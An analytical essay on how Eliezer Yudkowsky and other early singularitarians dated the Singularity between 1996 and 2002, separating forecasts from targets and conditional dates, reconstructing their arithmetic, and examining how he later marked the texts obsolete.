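# How early singularitarians disavowed or revised their takeoff and timeline claims

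## What the early singularitarians claimed and what counts as a revision

The early singularitarians were a small group of writers, most of them in touch through internet mailing lists, who argued between 1996 and 2001 that people would soon build an artificial intelligence smarter than themselves. Some thought the world might change beyond recognition within hours of its creation. The most prominent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned 17 in 1996 and wrote the first of these essays that year. He and others later marked many of the texts obsolete and moved the dates or stopped giving them, but often kept some form of the belief in a very fast transformation. Critics have since cited the early dates as evidence of poor judgement, and defenders have replied that some of those dates were never predictions. Which side is right depends largely on what each writer originally claimed.

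### The Singularity and the seed AI

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. In ordinary use, the word also covers the upheaval expected to follow. The term comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a passage quoted in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), Vinge recalls that when he extrapolated technology to the point of minds greater than his own, he found "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

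Other writers use the word "singularity" differently. The article *Singularity* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, uses his division into three schools. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, means the result of exponential trends in information technology. Vinge means a horizon past which humans cannot predict. The statistician I. J. Good had in mind an "intelligence explosion", in which a mind improves itself and so gets better at improving itself. A predicted date for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others, since exponential trends could transform an economy without any machine redesigning itself.

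Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the Singularity is desirable and works to bring it about. An older definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that progress would lead to a singularity, and Yudkowsky deliberately changed it so that belief alone no longer qualified. The change matters when reading the forecasts because the people who predicted dates for the Singularity were also trying to make it happen, and they wrote their forecasts and plans in the same documents.

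The means was to be a seed AI, which starts below human level but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and then use the added intelligence for the next redesign. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In a May 2000 notice on the site of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Yudkowsky briefly described a seed AI as one "that can understand and rewrite its own source code". The best existing example he could point to was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and circuit design.

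The argument that such a loop might run away starts from the premise that technology is a product of intelligence. If people build a mind smarter than their own, it should be better than they were at building minds, so its successor will be smarter again, and so on. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, said this effect "snowballs", in a statement that the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduces.

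Gordon Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, describes the loop in terms of processors. An AI learns chip design and designs a chip twice as fast as the one it runs on. Running on the new chip, it thinks twice as fast, so it designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so mathematically the speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but perhaps not before the AI had far surpassed human thought.

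This argument depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes *r* times as long as the one before, and the first takes *T* years, the total time is *T*/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. In Worley's example, *r* is ½. But if each doubling needs twice as much thought as the last, the faster chip only cancels the added difficulty, *r* equals 1, and doublings keep arriving every two years. If the difficulty triples each time, the intervals grow to three years, then four and a half, and there is no explosion. A factory also needs weeks or months to make a chip no matter how fast the designer thinks, which may be why Worley brings in nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to speed up the later rounds. Rewriting software avoids the factory delay but not the rising difficulty. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013)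 made this the central issue. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on investment, so that it could state formally which assumptions about those returns it thinks the historical record has already ruled out.

### Arrival and speed

The argument for the loop is equally strong or weak whether the first seed AI arrives in 2005 or 2300. The early texts therefore make two claims that need to be assessed separately. The timeline claim is about when advanced AI will arrive. The takeoff claim is about how long AI will take to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A hard takeoff, or "foom", lasts hours to weeks, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Someone could expect the first human-level AI in 2100 and superintelligence within days, or human-level AI in 2005 followed by fifty years of gradual improvement.

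When a forecast year passes without human-level AI, that counts against the timeline, but the claim that such an AI would race ahead within hours remains untested, so its author deserves neither blame nor credit for it yet. Until human-level AI exists, the evidence about takeoff speed is only indirect, such as the course of human evolution or the progress of chess programs, and people interpret it in opposite ways. However, a writer who thinks intelligence is easy to improve will probably expect both an early seed AI and a fast takeoff from it, so a badly wrong date is weak evidence against that view of intelligence.

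The early singularitarians did not always separate when the Singularity would arrive from how fast it would unfold. When Worley addresses when it will happen, he says that all Singularitarians' estimates fall between the time of writing and about 2030, then gives 2005 to 2010 as the nearest-term predictions for a *hard takeoff*. He adds that most of them thought that if the Singularity had not arrived by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it. Reaching 2031 with neither a Singularity nor a catastrophe would therefore count against the group's view. Present-day forecasters tend to distinguish timing from speed more carefully. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported its estimates of timelines and takeoff speeds separately and planned to update both about every quarter. One forecaster had just moved their median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a single milestone,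 the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

### The mailing lists and the Institute

The argument developed on the Extropians list, a mailing list for optimistic, mostly libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to exceed human limits). Not all of its members accepted it. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to contribute comments on Vinge's idea to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The debate then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks that September.

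Yudkowsky wanted his new Singularitarian list to be a place for work rather than debate. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reports three repeated complaints about the Extropians list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list admitted members only by approval and excluded the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle. It opened on 11 April 1999. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki gives the date as 11 March, an error that goes back to the list's own charter. The charter calls the day a Sunday, which fits 11 April but not 11 March. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) also still described the launch as a future event on 9 April.

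The SL4 list followed, with its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how much future technology a person can comfortably contemplate. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), he wrote that he ran it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, for advanced topics and not the basics.

On 27 July 2000 Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the Timelines chronology, its first stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent. The nonprofit received tax-exempt status in April 2001. Its announcement, which the Foresight Institute carried as *Singularity Institute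 receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as building the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. An organisation with that purpose needs a schedule, and many of the dates in a schedule are not meant as forecasts.

### Four things a year can mean

A point forecast gives the year in which its author expects an event. If the year passes without the event, the forecast has failed, but how badly depends on how sure the author was, which the year alone doesn't show. Sometimes the year is a median, meaning the author thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. Even well-judged medians pass without the event about half the time.

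A range forecast gives a start year and an end year, and the best ones also give a probability. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky gives nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with the 50% point at 2012. In 2013 there was little reason to fault this forecast, since nearly half the probability still lay ahead. The technology had not arrived by the end of 2020, an outcome within the 5% he had left for everything outside the wider range, so the forecast looks like a miss. A range without a probability is much harder to score, because its author can always reply that the start and end years were approximate.

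A target date is the date by which a planner wants something done. Yudkowsky sets 2010 as the target for a seed AI, with 2005 preferable, and adds in the same sentence that "this is not the most likely date". He set a deadline because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world and wanted AI to come first. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the message that announced the *Plan*, makes even the target conditional, "assuming we get started soon". A missed target shows that the plan failed, but it is weaker evidence than a missed prediction about what the planner believed. It is still some evidence, because nobody seriously sets a target he thinks is impossible, and a planner who names 2010 should be able to explain how anyone could finish by then.

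Yudkowsky invented the CRNS ("Current Rate, No Singularity") date, which is when a technology would arrive at the present pace if no other breakthrough came first. His CRNS dates for AI and for uploading human minds into computers therefore assume no help from advanced nanotechnology. He used these dates to work out what a plan had to speed up. He put AI at 2020 CRNS and nanotechnology at 2010, so AI had to gain about ten years to arrive before nanotechnology. This is why one document can give both 2010 and 2020 for AI without contradicting itself.

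A CRNS date is a conditional forecast, so it can fail only if its conditions hold. The nanotechnology range above was also in CRNS time. No Singularity occurred before 2020, so that condition held, but a defender could still argue that research had slowed below its 2000 pace. Hardly anyone can measure a "current rate" across a whole field, which makes a CRNS range harder to refute than a plain one.

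A date's precision doesn't show whether it was a target or a forecast. In October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a scenario in *>H: The next 100 months* that was exact to the day, in July 2007, and introduced it as his "hoped-for timeline". Such a date is easily quoted without its label, which makes a target look like a failed forecast. An author can just as easily claim, once the year has passed, that a failed forecast was only a target. Whether a date counts as a target or a forecast therefore has to be judged from the wording used at the time.

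### Five kinds of revision

Suppose a writer, Ana, publishes an essay in 1998 claiming that human-level AI will arrive by 2008. She says it will then far surpass humans within a day, because it will design ever faster chips for itself. She could later revise the essay in any of these ways.

| Kind of revision | What Ana does | What becomes of her two claims |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the text obsolete | In 2003 she adds a line at the top: "This essay is out of date." | Unclear; she may have dropped both, one or neither |
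| Moving a date | In 2006 she changes 2008 to 2025 | A new timeline; the one-day takeoff stands |
| Ceasing to give dates | From 2009 she answers every question about years with "I don't know" | The timeline lapses with nothing in its place; the takeoff stands |
| Narrowing a claim | She writes that a one-day takeoff *could* happen, where she had written that it would | The timeline stands; the takeoff claim is weaker and harder to refute |
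| Keeping a conclusion on new grounds | She drops the argument about chips and now expects the one-day takeoff because an AI could rewrite its own code | Both stand, the takeoff on a different argument |

A disavowal is an author's public statement that they no longer stand by a text, whether or not they identify which claims were wrong. Ana's line at the top might be one, or it might mean only that some details are out of date, not that the text was mistaken when written. Unless she gives a reason, readers can learn little from it about her current views.

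When a forecaster revises a date, the timing of the revision matters a lot. A good forecaster in Ana's position might change her date in 2006 and explain what she had learned since 1998. If Ana waited until January 2009, she may have changed it only because the original date had passed. If she then keeps moving the date so that it always falls within her expected lifespan, she fits the Maes-Garreau pattern, the alleged tendency of forecasters to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die.

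Stopping giving dates can be the most honest choice for someone who has realized how little she knows. But it also removes the only part of her view that could have been tested by waiting, and she may still act as though the event were near. Narrowing a claim to "could happen" creates a similar problem, because almost no evidence would refute it.

The hardest case to judge is when someone keeps a conclusion but gives new reasons for it. People often have several reasons for a belief, and when one fails the others may be enough. But if Ana had two independent reasons and lost one, she should be somewhat less sure than before. If her confidence in the one-day takeoff stayed the same while her argument for it changed completely, it is fair to suspect that neither argument was what convinced her.

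## Yudkowsky's dates from 1996 to 2001: the forecast moves closer

Yudkowsky's first revisions brought the Singularity nearer. In November 1996 he expected it in about 2025. Less than a year later he thought 2008 was the most likely year, and his best guesses stayed around there until at least January 2002. The Timelines chronology gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979, so he was 17 at the first of these forecasts and 22 at the last. Over the same years he also named dates by which he wanted the work finished, chiefly 2005 and 2010. He based these targets on a fear of nanotechnological war, not on an estimate of how hard AI would be. The targets are close enough to the forecasts that the two are easy to confuse.

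### From 2025 to 2008

Yudkowsky (1996) announced his first essay on the subject, *Staring into the Singularity*, on 18 November in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He meant it to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible, though he did not yet have a plan for doing so.

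Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) showed how he got a date. Writing to someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine, he set out the argument in six lines. He took the human brain to need 10¹⁷ operations per second and put current computing power at 10¹², doubling every eighteen months. Closing this 100,000-fold gap takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years, which leads to late 2021. After that, the computers do the research themselves, and the intervals shrink as in Worley's example. Starting from eighteen months, they add up to three years. The total comes to late 2024, which he gave as "approximately 2025".

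In the same letter he called these arguments "actually totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic, because a dish of doubling bacteria never outweighs the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. He still told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years.

The essay has a similar opening, which the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) copied out in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky runs through the same loop with a doubling time of two years, writes that the numbers "match in: 2021", and adds that he'd like to do it sooner. He may have carried the year over from the 1996 letter, where the hardware catches up with the brain in 2021, before the three years of runaway doubling.

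By October 1997 Yudkowsky had a much earlier date. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (Yudkowsky, 1997), he replied to Dan Clemmensen, who believed the Singularity might come any day. Yudkowsky agreed that it might, but thought 2008 the most probable time, using what he called "my oddest calculating method yet". He had noticed that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for every year that passed. If that continued, the estimate made in year *t* would be 2035 − (*t* − 1980), which equals *t* at 2007.5, or 2008 after rounding. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta". He kept 2025 as an outer limit.

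The software developer Hal Finney objected that the Singularity always seemed to be 20 to 30 years away, and doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted it for 2035. Yudkowsky (1997), answering from memory, attributed that prediction to the roboticist Hans Moravec, in 1980 or perhaps 1984. The next day Finney (1997) corrected him, noting that Moravec's *Mind Children* appeared in 1988 and predicted that $10 million supercomputers would be powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010, and $1,000 home computers by 2030.

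This correction invalidates Yudkowsky's calculation, which relied on only two points, one of them misremembered. If the expected date moved from 2030 in 1988 to 2020 in 1995, it was getting earlier by about 1.4 years per year, and on that trend the Singularity would arrive in 2005. But if the 1988 figure is 2010, the expected date was receding faster than time was passing, so the Singularity would never arrive. The result depends entirely on which of Moravec's computers is meant.

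Finney also objected more generally to extending curves. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine had extended the curve for the top speed of human travel and found that it would become infinite in 1982. Papworth made much the same point with a joke about Elvis impersonators, who at their current rate of growth would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. Finney guessed that chip-makers would hit a limit within ten years. Computers kept getting rapidly cheaper and faster over that decade, but 2008 still passed without a Singularity. The weak part of the Singularity forecast was the assumption that intelligence would follow once the hardware existed.

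### The race against nanotechnology

In 1999 Yudkowsky began to give two dates for AI at once. When someone on a mailing list asked where he got his forecast of 2020, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, explained that this was how long AI researchers would need "if I'm not running things". He would *like* to have it done by 2005, a wish that assumed his own project went ahead.

*The Plan to Singularity*, which he published on 1 January 2000, turns this into a method and gives each technology a CRNS date. For nanotechnology, he started with a prediction of 2015 that *Wired* had quoted in 1995 from Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate. He combined this with other experts' guesses and adjusted for later developments to get a probability curve with its midpoint at 2012. After some reported breakthroughs and large announced investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 "or earlier".

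His other figures are single years. He put AI at 2020, along with headbands linking a mind to a computer. He expected adults re-engineered to be more rational in 2015, and people whose brains had been modified in childhood to start contributing in 2030. He put uploading at 2040 and ubiquitous uploading at 2060. Yudkowsky called these "just my numbers - best guesses" and left their derivation for a page he might write someday, so the AI date lacks the visible support he gave for the nanotechnology curve.

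Yudkowsky used the numbers to work out which technologies could still arrive before nanotechnological weapons. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack these limitations. He expected governments and other powerful organisations to rush to develop nanoweapons and use them at once for blackmail or attack, while people inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control. He admitted that he found it hard to picture exactly how the chaos would unfold, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. But he thought there was a significant chance that nanotechnology would kill everyone, and that only minds better than human ones could reliably prevent this.

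Yudkowsky estimated that, at current rates, uploading would arrive thirty years after nanotechnology, and that money would do little to speed it up. He put AI only ten years behind nanotechnology and considered it easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. He concluded that AI was the technology to back and that it had to arrive between 2005 and 2010.

His nanotechnology curve also helps explain why he preferred 2005, though Yudkowsky doesn't do this calculation and what follows is a reconstruction. If the whole curve, including its midpoint, shifts two years earlier, the 65% range runs from 2005 to 2013 instead of from 2007 to 2015. If the other 35% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, there is a 17.5% chance that nanotechnology arrives before 2005. A team that finished its AI at the start of 2005 would then have about a five-in-six chance of beating nanotechnology, while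 a team that finished in 2010 would have an even chance.

His underlying rule for choosing between actions was to weigh the probability of each possible future by how good or bad that future would be. In his example, one action leads to a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of the Singularity, and another leads to chances of 20% and 45%. The second is better if averting a nanowar is worth more than half as much as reaching the Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done this arithmetic for a real decision, since getting the quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough. Under this rule, the target years marked the point at which delay would become too dangerous.

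A deadline set this way doesn't show whether anyone can meet it. The danger from nanotechnology would have called for 2010 even if AI had been a century away. Yudkowsky recognized this. Elsewhere in the *Plan* he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005, which he described as "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous", and he proposed two preparations in case nanotechnology came first. One was to design survival stations in space in advance, so that some of humanity would live through a nanowar. The other was to design a "brute-force" seed AI, which would make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous computing power that nanotechnology would provide.

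At this point he also thought a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding, so the *Plan* calls for free, openly shared software and an industry built around it. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note marking much of the *Plan* obsolete. He had dropped this strategy by then.

### The four reasons of January 2001

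Jim Fehlinger, who first learned of the Singularity from Yudkowsky's web articles, asked him about the changing date. Fehlinger remembered it as 2035 at first, when he would be 83, and then 2025, "a more comfortable target, for this baby boomer". The forecast was now 2008, before he would have retired or paid off his mortgage. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a breakthrough in software or in hardware.

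Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, warned Fehlinger on 17 January not to count on escaping the mortgage, because "the range still goes up to 2020". But he now thought 2025 was ridiculously late, and 2035 even more so. He didn't dispute Fehlinger's sequence of dates, though the surviving messages support only part of it. The 1996 letter gives 2025 and the October 1997 message gives 2008, but 2035 appears only as a date that Yudkowsky wrongly attributed to Moravec. Fehlinger said he was recalling 2035 from memory, and he may have mistaken someone else's forecast for Yudkowsky's.

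Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the shift. The main one was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers wired together. Previously he had imagined the whole human race pooling its machines to run the seed AI, as his October 1999 scenario shows. In that scenario, with its hoped-for date of July 2007, the Institute borrows the planet's spare computing power for a day. The *Plan*, less than three months later, proposed renting a supercomputer instead. He made that change because a worldwide network would attract regulators and protesters and could go wrong in too many ways, not because he thought the AI needed less power. By January 2001 he thought he could build the AI himself on a cluster, though a year earlier his design had required an industry.

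He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain that has to react quickly can't work through a long calculation step by step. Yudkowsky thought that it uses its billions of neurons largely to do in one step what is really a sequence of steps. He pointed out that a processor running at 200 cycles a second would need massive parallel power just for a spreadsheet, while a normal one doesn't. An AI on fast chips could do the steps in order, without most of the parallel hardware.

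The argument has some merit, because engineers do trade speed against parallel hardware. How much computing power an AI would save depends on how much of the brain's parallel work amounts to a sequence of steps, but Yudkowsky neither measured that nor derived the factor. He had been far less certain in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). There he wrote that a crude and almost unconscious seed AI might need a hundred times the power of the brain, but that human-equivalent ability might need only a tenth of the brain's power if human programmers were more efficient than the process by which the brain wires itself. After the 2001 cut, his estimate was at least a hundred times below the lower of these figures.

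His other reasons were faster outside progress and a change in the question. Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and to a lesser extent so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the Singularity. Advanced nanotechnology could supply much more powerful computers, so expecting it sooner gave him some reason to expect AI sooner too. He had badly overestimated how close advanced nanotechnology was.

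Yudkowsky also changed the question he was asking, and this change involved no new fact about AI. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to think that he would ever collect Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. To answer the first question, he only needed a date by which he was confident the Singularity would have happened, and 2025 was early enough because he would not turn 65 until 2044. For the second, he needed a date before which he was confident it would not happen. He could switch from one kind of date to the other without changing any of his probabilities, so some of the apparent move from 2025 to 2008 may not be a revision.

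### The arithmetic

Yudkowsky never explained how the lower computing requirement leads to a year, but we can reconstruct the calculation from his earlier figures. At one doubling every eighteen months, a factor of 1,000 takes ten doublings, or 15 years, and a factor of 10,000 takes a little over thirteen, or 20 years. Subtracting these from 2025 gives a range of 2005 to 2010, with a midpoint in 2007 or 2008.

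The match with his forecast is close, but it doesn't prove that he reasoned this way. He was already aiming for the same range in order to beat nanotechnology, and he had named 2008 more than three years earlier based on Moravec's supposed 2035, a calculation he no longer mentioned by 2001. It is therefore hard to treat the four reasons as the origin of the date. At most, they explain why he kept a date he had reached by a method he himself had found odd, and why he took it more seriously.

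The 1996 letter puts computing power at 10¹², and four years of doubling would raise it to about 7 × 10¹² by January 2001. The new requirement was only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, so computers would reach it within one to six years. Hardware was almost no longer the obstacle. The remaining wait was for software, which has no doubling time to extrapolate, so that part of the forecast depended on Yudkowsky's belief that he knew how to write it.

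Samantha Atkins, another reader of the list, pressed Yudkowsky on this point. She asked where he had written up the design and where she could find the development plans, the funding and the staff. She called his claims extravagant and asked, "Where is the beef?" She also wanted a write-up, some evidence and "hopefully some peer-review" for the idea that the brain's parallel power is mostly a substitute for speed.

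Yudkowsky (2001) answered on 18 January that he had said he *thought* he knew how to do it. He hadn't claimed to have written it down, drawn up an architecture, raised the money or hired anyone, all of which took time. He said he was visibly closer to a first line of code than a couple of years before, and invited her to compare the versions of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design document for a seed AI. The Institute would first obtain its tax exemption, then make the design detailed enough for highly intelligent engineers to start work, then find funding and engineers. So seven years before the date Fehlinger had asked about, there wasn't yet a design that engineers could start on.

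Yudkowsky told her to submit the idea to a peer-reviewed journal herself if she liked it. He didn't intend to build a career on it, and he hadn't built one on his older estimate either, which put human equivalence at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the date at 2025. He said his responsibility was to base his best guess on the best argument he could find, whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

This is a reasonable rule for choosing a central guess, since someone who has to plan can't wait for journal publication, and the older estimate of 10¹⁷ was no better established. But it doesn't determine how confident a forecaster should be. Yudkowsky had just used an argument he hadn't written up to change an essential number by a factor of up to 10,000, which by his own method moves the forecast by twenty years. The next argument might have moved it as far in the other direction, and a range from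 the mid-2000s to 2020 barely allows for that.

### The range from 2005 to 2020

Yudkowsky put probabilities on this range in October 2001, when Dan Clemmensen summarised the group's expectations. Clemmensen was still "on track for 2006", thought that Yudkowsky favoured 2008, and put most mainstream projections between 2020 and 2050. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, replied that he preferred a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, if world events continued more or less as usual. He added that this was for "a world with a Singularity Institute".

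The next day he clarified that the percentages gave the total chance of an earlier or later date. Eugene Leitl, another member, had observed that a forecaster who says 2040 or 2050 runs little risk of looking foolish, since by then he'll be in a home for the elderly or in a "dewar", the flask in which cryonics companies keep frozen bodies. Yudkowsky (2001) agreed that some people couldn't bear public embarrassment, and argued that this led them to plan for 2040 when 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". Without an organised drive for the Singularity he would extend the range to 2025, but no further. He called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, short of a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology. He wrote that he was exposing himself to "the test of fire" and accepted that he might be wrong.

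He was wrong. There was no nuclear war and no such revolt, yet no Singularity came by the end of 2020 or 2025. Missing the 2020 date might be excusable, because the Singularity Institute never became the sort of drive he had in mind, but 2025 was his limit for a world without such a drive. To his credit, anyone can check this, because he publicly stated his conditions, probabilities and years, and chose dates that would arrive before everyone had forgotten the forecast.

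The Institute published nearly the same numbers in 2001. Its forecast, worded as "our best guess", was that its AI would pass the human level "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The researcher Ben Garfinkel later quoted this sentence in a critique of Yudkowsky's record. The word "our" makes this the organisation's estimate as well as Yudkowsky's own. It was also bolder than the October curve, which covered the Singularity by any route. The 2001 forecast was about the Institute's own AI, so it could also have been wrong if another group had got there first.

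In January 2002 a correspondent remembered Yudkowsky predicting a hard takeoff in 2006, and also a range from 2008 to 2025. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) said he didn't recall the 2006 prediction and gave his current range as 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". The forecast had stopped moving closer. Its outer years hadn't changed since October, and although the more likely range now ran to 2015, that isn't necessarily a revision, since a curve that peaks around 2009 with a long late tail could put most of its weight between 2008 and 2015.

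### Which dates were forecasts and which were targets

| When | Date given | What kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Singularity in about 2025 | Forecast |
| October 1997 | 2008 most probable, 2025 at the latest | Forecast |
| September 1999 | AI in 2020 without him | Conditional forecast |
| September 1999 | AI by 2005 | Target |
| October 1999 | Singularity in July 2007 | Hope |
| January 2000 | Nanotechnology 2010, AI 2020, uploading 2040 | CRNS dates, so conditional forecasts |
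| January 2000 | Seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| January 2001 | Range "up to 2020" | Forecast |
| October 2001 | Peak at 2008 to 2010, nine-tenths between 2005 and 2020 | Forecast with probabilities |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |

*Staring into the Singularity* contains both a target date and a projection. A catalogue dates version 1.2.5 (Yudkowsky, 2001) to 27 May 2001. In its best-known passage on dates, which survives widely in quotation, Yudkowsky denies that he "projects" when the Singularity will occur and writes that he has a "target date". He would like it to be 2005, and thinks he would have a reasonable chance of achieving that through AI if someone gave him $100 million a year. The Singularity Institute would like to finish in 2008 or so. Yet the essay opens with a projection, the calculation that leads to 2021.

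The 2005 date in that passage is both a target and a forecast that depended on funding of $100 million a year. He never received the money, so nobody can show that he would have failed. In the *Plan* he had estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to get started. Since he thought a thousand times that amount every year offered a reasonable chance of a Singularity within four years, he must have believed that money and good engineers could solve the remaining problems quickly.

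The October messages show that Yudkowsky did make forecasts in 2001, although this passage alone might suggest otherwise. The two years he mentioned most were 2005 and 2008. He gave the Singularity less than a 5% chance of coming before 2005, so it is unfair to count that year as a failed prediction. But 2008 was a prediction as well as the date by which the Institute hoped to finish, because it was at the peak of his curve, which means he expected the plan to succeed roughly on schedule.

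## What Yudkowsky disavowed and why

From 2000 on, Yudkowsky attached warnings to much of what he had written as a young man, and in September 2008 he published a series of posts about his early mistakes. He used the warnings mostly to withdraw whole texts, and in the posts he explained in detail what he had got wrong about morality and how to build an AI. He did not specifically say in either the warnings or the posts that the forecast of 2008, the expectation of nanotechnology by about 2010 or the belief in a hard takeoff had been wrong.

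An author who retracts a text tells readers not to consult it for his present views, but he doesn't necessarily tell them which claims he has given up. Readers need to know that to work out what else depended on those claims.

### Notes on single documents

The earliest note is at the top of *The Plan to Singularity*. Yudkowsky wrote it between July 2000, when the Singularity Institute it mentions was created, and 25 April 2001, when he last modified the surviving copy. He lists four ways the plan had become obsolete. An AI industry might not be needed. The Institute no longer planned to develop its software in the open. The "technological timeline" had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI, which a private team would design. The sections on how to found an institute were no longer needed because one now existed.

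The third item meant fewer steps, not a change of date, because "Technological timeline" is the title of the part of the *Plan* that lists what to build and in what order. The text below the note still gives the target as 2010, or preferably 2005.

Yudkowsky's stated reason was that he thought he now understood seed AI better and might be able to build one with fewer resources. If the problem turned out to be harder, the old strategy would still be "a valid fallback plan". So the first text he marked obsolete was one he had come to think too cautious, and a reader who trusted the note would have expected AI sooner.

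Yudkowsky revised *The Singularitarian Principles* for a different reason. In October 2000 he asked a member of a mailing list what she thought of them, looked through them himself and noticed that they needed revision. In the version of 19 April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical", and that such ethics would look to humans like kindness and love. He now graded the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown". He also allowed that superintelligences might break humans up for spare atoms, and that they might be right to do so. These changes concerned only values, and in the preface he still imagined a Singularity that could be "over in milliseconds".

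That copy has no warning at the top, so Yudkowsky must have later added the one calling the document obsolete. A commenter who had seen the warning wrote that it was ostensibly there because Yudkowsky, in a few sentences of the long document, supported "the Singularity" rather than "a friendly Singularity".

A third text with a notice, *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), asked whether eternal life would be boring, and argued that a mind could enjoy itself forever by caring about an endless supply of new problems. The notice directs readers to his later sequence on LessWrong without naming any error in the essay, which means he added the notice in 2009 or later. The essay gives no date for the Singularity that he could have withdrawn, but it does show how unsettled his moral views were in January 2002. He wrote that if there was an objective morality, fun would probably be beside the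 point and the paper irrelevant.

The most useful notice concerns *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter that Yudkowsky also wrote in 2002. On his website's Singularity page, he says that he no longer considers the chapter's theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but that it still stands as "a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence evolved. He probably wrote this in 2006, since he expects the book to come out late that year and it came out in 2007. The notice is useful because he states both what he has dropped and what he has kept, which he doesn't do for a forecast in any of these notices.

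### "A different person"

Yudkowsky also disowned all his early work. On his homepage, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." The page mentions LessWrong, so this wording dates from 2009 or later.

An earlier wording called most of Yudkowsky's old writing "horrifically obsolete", with the same cut-off, but described 2002 to 2003 as "an iffy call". A reader quoted it in a comment asking him a question. Someone else replied with a link to one of the September 2008 posts, joking that they had "information from the future", so the question and the wording it quotes are probably older than that post. On his Singularity page, Yudkowsky used a cut-off one year later and called everything "dated 2002 or earlier" completely obsolete. That page lists a talk from 2007, so its present form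 can't be older than the talk.

Every version of the disavowal covers the forecasts he made from 1996 to October 2001. His last early forecast, from January 2002, falls within the cut-off on his website's Singularity page but outside the one on its homepage. The older wording places it in the "iffy" period.

Even for the earlier texts, the label that Yudkowsky shares none of his younger self's opinions can't be literally true. His younger self accepted I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and on the same homepage Yudkowsky describes the kind of AI he works on as one that could set off such an explosion. Readers have to find out for themselves which other opinions he kept. One reader took the label so literally that they told others a story Yudkowsky wrote in his early teens was by someone else with the same name. They withdrew the claim when another reader pointed out that the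 middle name matched too.

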